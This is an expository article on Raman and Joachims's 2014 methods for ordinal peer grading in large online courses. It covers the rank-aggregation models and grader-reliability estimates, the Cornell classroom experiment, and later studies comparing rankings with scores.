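# Thorsten Joachims and Karthik Raman on peer grading and ordinal human feedback

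## Peer grading and the case for asking for rankings

In peer grading, students mark one another's work. Teachers used it in ordinary classrooms long before the web, partly because students learn from seeing how others tackled the same assignment. It became necessary in the early 2010s, when free online courses began to enrol more students than any staff could grade. In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014), Karthik Raman and Thorsten Joachims proposed that students rank the work they see instead of scoring it. They gave methods for turning the rankings into grades and for estimating how reliably each student grades. Similar methods now combine people's judgments of AI output, a use the 2014 paper does not discuss.

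Both men were computer scientists at Cornell University. Joachims has been on Cornell's faculty since 2001 and won a major data-mining prize in 2020, partly for methods of inferring reliable preferences from people's behaviour, according to SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims*. Raman finished his doctorate in 2015 and now leads a team working on large language models, according to Google Research's page *Karthik Raman*.

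### Too many students for the staff

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, are typically free and open to anyone, and in 2014 they frequently had more than 20,000 students. Computers could mark multiple-choice quizzes at that scale, but neither they nor an instructor with a few teaching assistants could mark that many essays, design projects or research reports. Peer grading avoids a shortage of graders because the number of graders grows with the number of students. However, these graders have no training, and some have little interest in grading.

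A Coursera course on human-computer interaction, taught by Scott Klemmer of Stanford, was the first large online class to try peer grading. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. Students first practised on submissions that staff had already graded, until their grades came close to the staff's or they had done five. Each student then graded five classmates' submissions against a rubric, and each submission received the median of its peer grades. In the second run of the course, 65.5% of the grades fell within 10% of the staff grade. Students also rated work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from elsewhere.

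Software can now do some of this grading. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Impey and colleagues in which the language model GPT-4 outperformed peer grading in three MOOCs. Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* (2024) describes a test in which an AI system graded about 300,000 submissions and gave grades that were on average 3% lower than those from peers. In 2014, though, only students were available in sufficient numbers to grade, and the open question was what to ask them for.

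### Scores and rankings

Most peer grading systems collect cardinal feedback, which is a judgment on an absolute scale, such as 7 out of 10 or B-minus. Ordinal feedback is a judgment of order only, such as "this report is better than that one". Suppose Maya and Tom both grade reports X, Y and Z. Maya gives them 9, 8 and 7. Tom, who is used to stricter marking, gives them 7, 4 and 2. Their scores differ for every report, so a report's average will depend heavily on how many strict graders happen to receive it. But both rank X above Y and Y above Z.

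Raman and Joachims expect this kind of disagreement to be common, since students bring their idea of a B+ from whatever university they attended. The scale may also be uneven, with the gap between A+ and A differing from the gap between C+ and C. If students only rank, the algorithm has to construct the scale for them. But a ranking leaves out how good the reports are in absolute terms. The three reports Maya ranks might be the best in the class, and she would still put Z last. Only rankings from other graders, who compare Z with weaker work, can show that it is good.

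Joachims had faced the same choice a decade earlier, in web search. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) wanted to train a search engine on users' clicks instead of expert judgments, since a log of clicks costs almost nothing to collect. Counting every clicked page as relevant fails because users look only at the top of the list and click on the most promising links there, however good or bad those are. On one university's search engine, the average rank of the clicked links was nearly the same for three ranking methods (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04), although people judged the methods to differ substantially in quality.

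So Joachims extracted comparisons from the clicks. A user who scans down the page and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 has passed over links 2, 4, 5 and 6. That suggests that link 3 is better than link 2, and that link 7 is better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. It does not show that any of the clicked links is good. Joachims's Ranking SVM (named after the support vector machine, a standard learning method) scores each page with a weighted sum of features, such as the match between the query and the page's title. The weights are chosen so that the scores contradict few of the comparisons. Trained on 260 queries from about 20 users, the Ranking SVM produced rankings that drew more clicks than Google's on 29 test queries and fewer on 13. An eye-tracking study that Joachims describes in *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search* supported the premise that clicks accurately indicate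 relative preferences.

Peer grading has a requirement that search did not. Raman and Joachims want to estimate both the quality of every assignment, as either a full ranking or a number for each, and the accuracy of each grader. They express a grader's accuracy as a single positive number called the grader's reliability, written η (eta). Estimating reliability allows unreliable feedback to carry less weight in the grades. It also lets an instructor count the quality of a student's grading toward that student's own grade, which gives students a reason to grade carefully. Raman and Joachims consider this second use more important.

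Ordering the assignments is a case of rank aggregation, which means combining several people's rankings, often of different subsets, into one. Elections and search engines that merge other engines' results also do this, but their methods don't transfer easily to peer grading. Voting rules usually aim to find the winner and count every voter alike, and merged search results only need the top few entries to be right. A course needs the whole order, including the middle, from graders who have each seen perhaps ten assignments out of a far larger number. Crowdsourcing, where companies pay many strangers for small judgments of uneven quality, is the closest case because the reliability of each worker matters there too. Raman and Joachims adapted several classical probability models of rankings to these conditions.

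### The cardinal alternative

The leading method at the time kept the scores and tried to correct them. Piech, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, worked with two runs of Klemmer's course: 7,240 students, 13,972 submissions and 63,199 peer grades. Their basic model, PG1, assumes that every submission has a true score *s*, and that every grader has a bias *b* (a habit of marking high or low) and a reliability. With η for the reliability, the grade *y* that a grader gives to a submission follows a normal distribution:

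*y* ~ Normal(*s* + *b*, 1/η)

The first term is the centre of the distribution and the second is its variance, so a higher η means less scatter. For example, a grader with a bias of +6 points and an η of 1/25 has a standard deviation of 5 points. If a submission's true score is 80, this grader's marks centre on 86, and about two-thirds of them fall between 81 and 91.

Nobody observes *s*, *b* or η directly, and the estimates depend on one another. It is hard to tell whether a grader marks high without knowing the submissions' true scores, which are hard to estimate without knowing who marks high. Piech and colleagues handled this by assuming that biases average out to zero across graders and using iterative algorithms to estimate all the quantities together. They also tried two extensions. PG2 carries a grader's bias over from one assignment to the next. PG3 ties a grader's reliability to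 the score of the grader's own submission, since students who did well on an assignment tended to grade it somewhat better.

Piech and colleagues tested the models on a few submissions per assignment that had each been graded by about 160 students. They repeatedly drew four of those grades at random, computed the score that each model would have given, and measured its distance from the "true" score. On the first run of the course, the root mean squared error was 7.95 percentage points with the median and 5.30 with PG3, a cut of one third. On the second run it fell from 6.43 to 4.73, which they report as a 31% cut, although those figures give 26%. The second run is also the fairer test, because they had designed the models on data from the first. The headline gain of "over 30%" is therefore slightly generous, but the gain is large on both runs.

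Correcting bias accounted for 95% of the reduction, and estimating each grader's reliability added almost nothing. When Piech and colleagues simulated data that fitted PG1 exactly, the model still estimated reliability poorly from four grades per student, and the estimates made a notable difference only once students graded more than ten assignments. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such estimates to reward careful graders.

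The "true" score in this test was the average of the 160 or so student grades, rather than a score set by an expert. A second version of *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* defends this choice because the volunteer staff graders were inconsistent with one another and the student average seemed to follow the rubric more accurately. That may well be right, but the test then measures how well the grades of four students predict the average grade of 160, and a mistake shared by most of the class counts as correct. Piech and colleagues noticed that students tended to mark weak work too high and strong work too low, which may be such a mistake.

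Raman and Joachims make three objections to this approach, and they are not equally strong. The most basic is that it requires scores, and students use different scales. The bias term corrects for some of this. If Tom had marked every report three points below Maya, the model would add three points and the two would agree. But Tom's marks are 2, 4 and 5 points below hers, so no single correction can remove all three differences. What remains goes into the noise term. If most of the class marks like Maya, Tom's estimated reliability drops, even though he ranked the reports in the same order as she did.

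Raman and Joachims also dislike PG3's incentive, which is that students who grade accurately raise the estimated scores of their own submissions. They consider this inappropriate when a group shares one project, as in their own class, or when the graders are outside reviewers with no submission. They add that a separate mark for grading is easier to explain and justify to students. These are fair points, but they apply only to PG3. PG1 estimates reliability independently of the grader's own work, and its error on the first run was 5.40, against 5.30 for PG3, so an instructor who drops PG3 loses very little accuracy.

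Their remaining complaint is that every student must grade some assignments that the instructor has already graded, which seems wasteful when a student can grade only a few. Klemmer's course did give each student a staff-graded submission for every assignment. But Piech and colleagues ran their models without the staff grades, and the formula doesn't require them, so the complaint applies more to the course than to the model. That leaves mainly the objection about scales, and its strength depends on whether people are better at comparing than at scoring.

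### Are people better at comparing?

Raman and Joachims rely on earlier research, including work in psychology and on judging search results, for the claim that ordinal feedback is easier to give and more reliable. Shah, Bradley and colleagues (2013), at the University of California, Berkeley, make the case for peer grading in particular. In *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs*, they argue that comparisons are more robust than scores when the evaluators lack expertise. A student's scale can shift over time or with the quality of the other answers, and five or ten grades are too few to learn the pattern and correct for it. Picking the better of two answers doesn't require a scale. Shah and colleagues add that comparing takes less effort, so each student could do more of it, and that it leads to more concrete comments because the grader can point to what the other answer did better.

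People can order things more accurately by comparing them directly than by scoring each one, even though scores can be sorted and so should contain everything that comparisons do and more. Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some workers estimated the ages of people in photographs, while others saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. The direct comparisons were wrong 12.89% of the time, and comparisons derived from the numerical estimates were wrong 17.45% of the time. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6.54% and 13.50%, and a further 15.69% of the derived comparisons were ties. It seems that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so the argument for scores doesn't hold for human judges, although it is mathematically sound.

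Guessing ages, however, is very different from grading essays. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) covers seven tasks. Direct comparison was faster and less error-prone in all of them, but the size of the advantage varied enormously. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for comparisons and 46% for estimates converted to comparisons. For the quality of advertising taglines, probably the task most like grading, the rates were 29% and 31%, and because there were no right answers, these figures measure only how often people disagreed. A comparison also carries less information than a score, so it is better overall only when its noise is low enough.

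The 2013 paper included one test on real coursework, from the third run of Klemmer's course. Shah and colleagues converted 7,242 numerical grades into 16,310 comparisons, held some back, and tried to predict them. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item is preferred to another depends on the difference between their hidden scores. The model mispredicted 27.2% of the held-back comparisons, while the plain median of the numerical grades mispredicted 24.1%. When they gave more weight to the judgments of students whose own estimated skill was higher, the error fell to 24.2%, about the same as the median's. They found this encouraging, given how much information the conversion discards. But every comparison came from a score, so the test could not show whether students compare essays better than they score them. Shah and colleagues expected that they would, but had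 no classroom data to check.

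## How the models turn rankings into grades and reliability estimates

Shah and colleagues used one model, Bradley–Terry. Raman and Joachims adapted four that statisticians and psychologists had developed between the 1920s and the 1970s: Mallows, Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce. Each gives the probability that a grader will produce a particular ranking, given the true order of the assignments or their true scores. To fit a model, a computer searches for the order or scores that would make the graders' actual rankings most likely.

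### Mallows: counting disagreements

The Mallows model assumes that there is one central ranking and that graders' rankings scatter around it. The Kendall-τ distance, *d*, measures how far a grader's ranking is from the centre by counting the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If the central ranking is X, Y, Z and a grader answers Y, X, Z, the distance is 1, because only X and Y have swapped. The reversal Z, Y, X has a distance of 3. The probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance:

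P(ranking) = exp(−*d*) / *C*

*C* is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(−*d*) over every possible ranking. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three reports have six possible rankings, at distances of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 from the central ranking, so *C* is about 2.06. The central ranking has a probability of 0.49, each ranking with one swap has 0.18, and the fully reversed ranking has 0.02.

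With ten reports the sum would run over 3.6 million rankings, but for the Kendall-τ distance it reduces to a short product:

*C* = 1 × (1 + e⁻¹) × (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) × …

The constant has one factor for each report the grader ranked, so it depends only on the length of the list. This makes it easy to combine rankings from graders who saw different subsets of the reports.

Graders may also leave ties. Raman and Joachims treat a tie as indifference and add up the probabilities of all the strict rankings that fit it. A ranking that ties X and Y ahead of Z fits both X, Y, Z and Y, X, Z, so its probability is 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67. A ranking that ties everything fits every strict ranking, so its probability is 1 whatever the central ranking is, and it has no influence on the central ranking.

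If there are no ties, the best central ranking is the Kemeny-optimal ranking, the one with the fewest total disagreements with the graders. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time once the list is long. The difficulty comes from cycles. Suppose three graders rank three reports X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. Any ranking has to overrule one of these majorities, and when many cycles overlap, the best majority to overrule in one cycle depends on the choices made in the others. Trying every order is infeasible, since 44 reports can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ ways.

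Raman and Joachims settle for a greedy algorithm that fills the ranking from the top. For each unplaced assignment, it counts how often graders ranked another unplaced assignment above it and subtracts how often they ranked it above another unplaced one. The assignment with the lowest result takes the next place, and the algorithm repeats the count without it. If two graders prefer B to A and one prefers A to B, A's result is 2 − 1 = 1 and B's is 1 − 2 = −1, so B goes first. Volkovs and Zemel (2012) point out in *A Flexible Generative Model for Preference Aggregation* that greedy methods for such models often have no guarantee of how close they get to the best ranking.

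An even simpler shortcut, similar to the Borda count used in elections, adds up the ranks each assignment received and sorts by the total. This is crude when graders see different subsets, because third out of three counts the same as third out of ten. An assignment with more graders also gets a larger total and so a worse place, although averaging the ranks would fix that.

The plain Mallows model gives an order but no grades, and it counts a swap of two nearly equal reports as heavily as a swap of two very different ones. Raman and Joachims therefore propose a score-weighted version, in which each misordered pair adds the difference between the two reports' estimated scores to the distance between rankings. If X, Y and Z have scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, swapping X and Y adds 0.1 and swapping Y and Z adds 1.9. This version is harder to compute because the normalising constant no longer reduces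 to a product. For a grader with seven assignments, it requires a sum over 5,040 rankings.

### Models that start from scores

The other three models give every assignment a hidden score *s* from the outset. The Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two scores, is:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

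Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Like the rankings, the scores can't show whether the class as a whole did well or badly, so someone still has to decide where a B ends and a C begins. Raman and Joachims use an assignment's percentile within the class as its grade and leave letter grades to the usual grading on a curve.

Thurstone's model has a similar form, but it assumes that the grader perceives the quality of each assignment with normally distributed random error and prefers whichever seems better. The chance of preferring *i* to *j* is then Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ has no simple formula, which makes this model slower to fit.

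Both models work on pairs, so they split a ranking of seven assignments into 21 comparisons and treat each one as a separate piece of evidence, although a grader who puts X above Y and Y above Z has already settled the order of X and Z. Plackett–Luce avoids this problem by giving a probability to the whole ranking. In this model, the grader picks the best assignment first, then the best of the rest, and so on, and the chance of each pick is proportional to exp(*s*). If X, Y and Z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking X first is 0.67 and the chance of then picking Y over Z is 0.73, so the ranking X, Y, Z has a probability of 0.49.

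That happens to equal the Mallows figure, but the models give different probabilities to some incorrect rankings. Under Mallows, both rankings with a single swap have a probability of 0.18. Under Plackett–Luce, Y, X, Z has a probability of 0.22 and X, Z, Y has 0.18, even though the gaps between neighbours are equal. Plackett–Luce also assumes that the relative chance of picking X over Y doesn't depend on what else is in the pile. In peer grading, this means that a brilliant third report doesn't change how a student compares the other two. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that critics often find this assumption too restrictive.

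Raman and Joachims treat ties in the pairwise models as missing comparisons. Their Plackett–Luce formula compares each assignment only with those ranked strictly below it, so it doesn't compare tied assignments with each other. This discards some information, since a careful grader's tie suggests that two assignments are close in quality. Fang and colleagues list older extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that model ties explicitly.

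In all three models, finding the scores is a convex problem, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit won't get stuck at scores that are only locally best, wherever it starts. But the best fit may not have finite scores. If an assignment wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so its Bradley–Terry estimate goes to infinity, as Volkovs and Zemel observe. Raman and Joachims prevent this with a prior, an assumption made before seeing any rankings. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, which penalizes extreme scores.

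### One reliability number per grader

So far every grader counts alike. Adding a reliability η for each grader takes one change to each formula:

| Model | Every grader alike | With reliability η |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows | exp(−*d*) / *C* | exp(−η*d*) / *C*(η) |
| Bradley–Terry | σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) | σ(η(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)) |
| Thurstone | Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) | Φ(√η (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)) |
| Plackett–Luce | picks proportional to exp(*s*) | picks proportional to exp(η*s*) |

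In Bradley–Terry, η scales the score gap that the grader perceives. With a true gap of 1, a grader whose η is 0.1 prefers the better assignment with a probability of about 0.52, which is close to chance. The probability rises to 0.73 when η is 1 and 0.88 when η is 2. Thurstone's model uses the square root of η because η there is the inverse of a variance, as in the cardinal model of Piech and colleagues. Values of η therefore aren't directly comparable across models.

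The greedy algorithm for Mallows weights each grader's comparisons by their reliability, η. Suppose the two graders who prefer B to A each have an η of 0.3, while the one who prefers A has an η of 1. A's result is now 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 and B's is 0.4. The lowest result still goes first, so A is placed ahead of B because the one reliable grader outweighs the two unreliable ones.

Such parameters existed before 2014. *Unsupervised Rank Aggregation with Distance-Based Models* (Klementiev, Roth and Small, 2008) showed how to fit an earlier Mallows model from Lebanon and Lafferty, which has one expertise parameter per judge, without knowing any true rankings. In one test, the judges were 38 search systems that had all answered the same 50 queries, so each judge's expertise could be estimated from 50 rankings, whereas a student typically provides only one. Volkovs and Zemel multiplied score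 gaps by a number between 0 and 1 that they called a judge's adherence to the consensus.

The closest precursor is Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, who modelled the reliability of paid crowd workers. Their η is the probability that a worker agrees with the true preference in a pair, and they put it into Bradley–Terry as a mixture:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = η σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + (1 − η) σ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)

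A perfect worker has an η of 1. A spammer who answers at random has an η of 0.5, and the model ignores those answers. A worker who misread the instructions and always picks the wrong item has an η of 0, and the model reverses those answers. Raman and Joachims's formula can't reverse answers because it allows only positive values of η.

The two formulas also differ on easy comparisons. If a worker is right 64% of the time when the gap is 1, η is 0.8 in Chen and colleagues' mixture and 0.57 in Raman and Joachims's scaled gap. When the gap is 5, the mixture gives that worker an 80% chance of being right, and the scaled gap gives 95%. The mixture seems better suited to workers who sometimes don't look at the items at all, and the scaled gap to workers who look but have trouble telling them apart.

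The reliability parameter η came from earlier work. In their 2014 paper, Raman and Joachims brought it to peer grading and added it in the same way to four families of models, which made the families comparable. They also invented the score-weighted Mallows model. They treated η as a result in its own right, whereas the earlier work used it mainly to get a better ranking.

### Estimating both at once

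As in the cardinal model, scores and reliabilities depend on one another, so Raman and Joachims alternate between fitting each. They first set every η to 1 and fit the scores. Then they hold the scores fixed and fit the reliabilities, refit the scores with those reliabilities, and repeat. They used ten rounds in their experiments on finding unreliable graders.

Jin, Xu and colleagues studied the same procedure mathematically in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019). They describe Raman and Joachims's models as "completely different" from theirs, but for pairs the Bradley–Terry formulas are identical apart from the letter used for reliability. They prove that the fit is convex in the scores if the reliabilities are fixed, and in the reliabilities if the scores are fixed. It isn't convex in both together, because the formula multiplies the scores by the reliabilities.

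Suppose that five graders rank the reports one way and five rank them in reverse. Leaving priors aside, one good solution gives the first five high reliabilities and adopts their order, and an equally good one does the same for the other five. Halfway between these solutions, all the scores are equal, which fits neither group well. Which solution the algorithm reaches therefore depends on where it starts. Jin and colleagues guarantee convergence to the right answer only from a starting point already near it.

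Simulations by Chen and colleagues show that trusting everyone at the start, as Raman and Joachims do, can fail badly when workers are usually wrong. Chen and colleagues had 100 simulated workers compare pairs from 100 items, and their method started from the same assumption. When the average worker was right two-thirds of the time, the method ordered 87% of pairs correctly, against 80% for plain Bradley–Terry. When the average worker was right only a third of the time, it ordered 11% correctly, close to a complete reversal. Checking each worker on five pairs with known answers, and starting from those results, raised the 11% to 90%. Chen and colleagues expected crowds that were wrong this often to be rare in practice.

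Reliabilities need priors for much the same reason that scores do. If a grader's ranking matches the fitted ranking exactly, raising η always makes the grader's ranking more probable, so without a prior the best estimate would be infinite. The priors also set the scale in the three score models, where stretching all the scores and shrinking the reliabilities to match leaves every probability unchanged.

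Raman and Joachims give η a Gamma prior, which covers only positive numbers, with parameters 10 and 0.1. If 0.1 is the scale parameter, the prior has a mean of 1 and is quite strong. Under plain Mallows, a grader who ranked four reports exactly as the consensus did would get an η of about 1.02, and one who ranked them exactly backwards would get 0.63. The best grader would then carry only about 1.6 times the weight of the worst. A student who tied all four reports would provide no evidence of reliability or unreliability and would get 0.9, the prior's most likely value. That is more than a student would get for honestly misordering two of the six pairs, so an instructor who rewards a high η should probably limit ties.

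These models are all fitted without the true grades, so η measures a grader's agreement with the consensus ranking that the model infers from all the graders together. If most graders are careful and make different mistakes, the consensus should be close to the truth, and η will be a fair measure of accuracy. But a student who notices a flaw that everyone else missed will get a lower η for it. And if most of the class overrates long reports, the students who do so will get the higher reliabilities.

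### How much unequal weights help

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, give a theorem that supports modelling reliability. For judges who follow the scaled-gap formula, they compare a fit that estimates each judge's reliability with one that sets every reliability to 1. According to the theorem, the first fit is more efficient when judges differ in reliability, meaning that its score estimates vary less from one large sample to another. The second fit generally converges to a pseudo-true value instead of the true scores. The variances are comparable only if both fits use the same unit, for example an average reliability of 1, because shrinking every score also shrinks its variance.

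The theorem assumes that judgments are independent, given the true scores and reliabilities, and that the model is correctly specified, meaning that judges err as the formula describes. Both assumptions are doubtful in peer grading. The 21 pairs in a ranking of seven reports are not independent, and students taught by the same lecturer may share misconceptions. The theorem also applies to a fixed group of judges who each make more and more comparisons. A larger class has more graders, but each still ranks only a handful of assignments.

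The gain on real judgments has been small. Chen and colleagues asked 624 crowd workers which of two texts was harder to read, collecting 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. In their best setting, plain Bradley–Terry ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly, a version that scaled the gap, based on the work of Volkovs and Zemel, 68.6%, and their own mixture model 69.8%. In a test that Xie and colleagues built on the same collection, the scaled-gap version did best. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.375 with the true reading levels, compared with 0.354 for the mixture model and 0.340 for plain Bradley–Terry. Each worker made about 20 comparisons, roughly as many as a student provides by ranking seven assignments.

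## The classroom experiment and later challenges to its findings

Raman and Joachims tested their models on a Cornell course for senior undergraduates and master's students. About 170 students took it, and nine teaching assistants (TAs) helped the instructor grade. Students spent eight weeks on a project in groups of three or four, then presented a poster and submitted a report of about ten pages. The class was large enough to produce many peer reviews, but the staff could still grade everything themselves.

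In the experiment, 148 students wrote 996 reviews of 42 posters (about 24 per poster), and 153 students wrote 586 reviews of 44 reports (about 13 per report). A student typically reviewed seven posters and four reports, picked at random. Each review contained a score from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 10 ("perfect") and a written justification. Students knew that the quality of their reviews would count toward their own grades.

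The final grades for the reports were independent of the students' reviews. The instructor and the head TA each read and graded half of the reports, using the TAs' reviews but without seeing the students' reviews. For the posters, a TA who had already graded the poster read all of its reviews, including the students', and weighed their arguments before setting the final grade. The students could therefore influence the poster grades that their reviews were later compared with.

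### How accurate the peer grades were

The measure of accuracy was the Kendall-τ error, the share of pairs that a method orders differently from a target ranking, such as the one implied by the final grades. An error of 0% means full agreement, 100% means a complete reversal, and a random order averages 50%. The 44 reports form 946 pairs, so if no final grades tie, an error of 25% means that about 237 pairs are in the wrong order. Pairs that tie in the target ranking don't count. A tie in the method's own ranking counts as half an error, because otherwise a method could score 0% by ranking all the reports equal.

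Most methods had errors of 20% to 30% against the final grades for both posters and reports, with large standard deviations. On the posters, no method was significantly worse than another. On the reports, the Mallows variants did better than the cardinal model and some of the other ordinal models. Simply averaging the students' scores also did surprisingly well, even though it does not model the graders, which is a reason for caution about every model in the comparison.

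The cardinal model was a simplified version of PG1 that left out the bias term, which had produced almost all of the improvement for Piech and colleagues. Raman and Joachims chose it because it was more accurate on their data than the version that estimated each grader's bias and reliability. Seven posters or four reports per student may be too few to estimate either.

Whether an error of 20% to 30% is good depends on how well the staff would do. The experiment provides two reference points, given here with their standard deviations:

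| Kendall-τ error | Posters | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| One TA per assignment, compared with the final grades | 22.0% ± 16.0 | 22.2% ± 6.8 |
| TAs compared with one another | 47.5% ± 21.0 | 34.0% ± 13.8 |

The comparison with the final grades favors the TAs, because whoever set those grades had seen the TAs' grades. Comparing the TAs with one another avoids this problem, and on the posters they agreed barely more than chance would predict. Group members took turns presenting, so two TAs may have heard different people explain the same poster, and each TA also graded on a personal scale. The students' combined rankings predicted the TAs' poster grades much better than other TAs did, and predicted their report grades about equally well. But each comparison was between a single TA and many students, about 24 for the posters and 13 for the reports. The results are therefore good evidence that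 a group of students that size can stand in for a TA, but they don't show that one student can.

Accuracy declined only gradually when Raman and Joachims discarded some of the reviewers, or some of each reviewer's reviews. They also split the reviewers at random into two halves, whose rankings agreed with each other better than the TAs' did, especially on the posters.

### Lazy graders

To test whether η could identify careless graders, Raman and Joachims added ten simulated "lazy" graders to the class. These gave random scores with the same mean and variance as the real students' scores, so they would not be easy to spot. When all the graders were ranked by η, Mallows variants placed all ten lazy graders among the 20 least reliable on the posters, and about 70–80% of them on the reports, where there was less data on each grader. By chance, only one or two of the ten would have been in that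 group.

Most ordinal models did significantly better at this than the cardinal model. For almost all methods, estimating η also worked better than fitting a ranking without it and then checking how far each grader was from the result. Still, the bottom 20 always included at least ten real students, and on the reports it included 12 or 13. Nobody knows how carefully those students graded, so an instructor would need to look at their reviews before penalizing them.

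Lazy graders did little damage to the grades themselves. Even with 100 of them, about 40% of all graders, the error in most cases changed little compared with its normal variation. It sometimes fell, mostly for methods that had initially done poorly. Random errors tend to cancel out, so this is the easiest kind of bad grading for a method to handle.

Students also had to find the exercise worthwhile. In an end-of-course survey answered by 120 students, about 68% found their peers' feedback at least somewhat helpful, and 74% found giving feedback valuable. These answers concern the written comments as much as the grades.

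### Asking students for real rankings

The students in this experiment gave scores, not rankings, and the ordinal models received only the order that those scores implied. The experiment therefore shows that judgments can be combined about as well using only their order as using the full scores. It can't show that people rank better than they score, because the students never ranked anything. Raman and Joachims noted that accuracy might improve if students didn't have to worry about what each grade meant.

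*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) tested ordinal peer grading in a University of Hamburg course with 219 students and 19 homework exercises, all of which TAs also graded. For two of the exercises, each student ranked five submissions without scoring them. The combined rankings matched the TAs' grades rather poorly. The Borda count, which only adds up positions, did as well as the more complex models on one exercise and better on the other. Many students reported that they had made less effort than usual, because a quick ranking was easier to come up with than quick grades. The ease that advocates of rankings count as an advantage therefore also makes skimming easier. However, two exercises are a small sample, and they may have been hard to grade in any format.

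On the other exercises, students gave scores, and Sajjadi and colleagues ran Raman and Joachims's own software on the rankings those scores implied. Every ordinal model did worse than the plain average of the scores. This was a harsh test because on most exercises each student scored only two submissions, which yields at most one comparison. The ordinal models did substantially better when students scored five. But estimating graders' reliability raised the error by 1 to 3 percentage points on most exercises. Models like PG1 didn't beat the average either, although they had beaten it easily on simulated data.

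The most likely explanation is that the students made the same mistakes. The TAs gave some submissions no points while peers gave them high marks, typically because many reviewers had missed an error in the solution. No model can correct this from the peer grades alone. Shared mistakes should be less of a problem for project reports, which have no single right answer, and Sajjadi and colleagues accept that their negative result may be specific to courses like theirs.

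### Combining scores and rankings

Students score one another generously, a problem that rankings avoid. At Cornell, the average peer score was about 8.2 and the average final grade about 7.5, so the students used only a narrow part of the scale. The problem was worse in the classes that Dery (2024) studied in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*. In ten sessions at Ariel University in Israel, students rated one another's presentations on a five-point scale. Of 97 projects, 85 received a median of "Outstanding" or "Very Good", and none had a median below "Good".

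Dery therefore built an app that collects both kinds of feedback. A student rates each project, and whenever two projects get the same rating, the app asks which is better. Students could answer these questions, which suggests that they often prefer one project to another even when they rate both "Outstanding". On average they answered between 6.5 and 14.6 questions per session, less than 40% of the number needed to compare every pair. The resulting rankings had fewer ties than those from ratings alone.

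The app didn't let students say that two projects were equally good, so some of the stated preferences may have been arbitrary. There were no instructor grades to check them against. The final ranking reversed only about 2.6% of the pairs in a ranking by average rating, so the extra questions mainly separated projects that the ratings had left tied or nearly tied.

A statistical model can also combine cardinal and ordinal grading. Mi and Yeung (2015), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Boosting Cardinal and Ordinal Peer Grading in MOOCs*, used peer grades from a Coursera course on science and society in China. They extended the cardinal models of Piech and colleagues, and the extended versions beat conventional ordinal models even at ranking the assignments. They then used the cardinal model's predictions as the prior for an ordinal model, which improved both the scores and the ranking.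 The combined model starts from the predicted scores, instead of assuming that every assignment is average, and adjusts them using the comparisons.

### Why scores can beat rankings even when scales are arbitrary

Wang and Shah (2019) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can carry useful information beyond their order, even when nothing is known about each grader's scale. This contradicts the usual defence of rankings, which holds that only the order means anything in that case. Nihar Shah had been the lead author of the 2013 case for ordinal peer grading.

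In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two reports, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale can be anything at all, provided that a better report would get a higher score from that reviewer. Rankings are useless here because each reviewer sees only one report, so an ordinal method can do no better than guess. Always choosing the report with the higher score isn't reliably better, since one reviewer may be so lenient that the choice depends only on who got which report. Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-scored report with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

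P(choose the higher-scored report) = (1 + *w*) / 2, where for example *w* = gap / (1 + gap)

Suppose that reviewer 1 would give the worse report 1 and the better report 5, while the more lenient reviewer 2 would give them 6 and 8. If reviewer 2 gets the better report, it scores 8 against 1, and the rule picks it with a probability of 0.94. If reviewer 2 gets the worse report, the better report trails by 5 to 6 but still has a 0.25 chance of being picked. The average is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The rule beats guessing for any pair of scales because both reviewers would score the better report higher, so if it trails in one assignment, it leads by a larger margin in the other.

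Wang and Shah extend the idea to full rankings. Their method starts with an order that fits all the comparisons, then uses the scores to order some neighbouring pairs that the comparisons leave undecided. If every true order is equally likely in advance, this method is more likely to recover the exact order than any method that uses only rankings.

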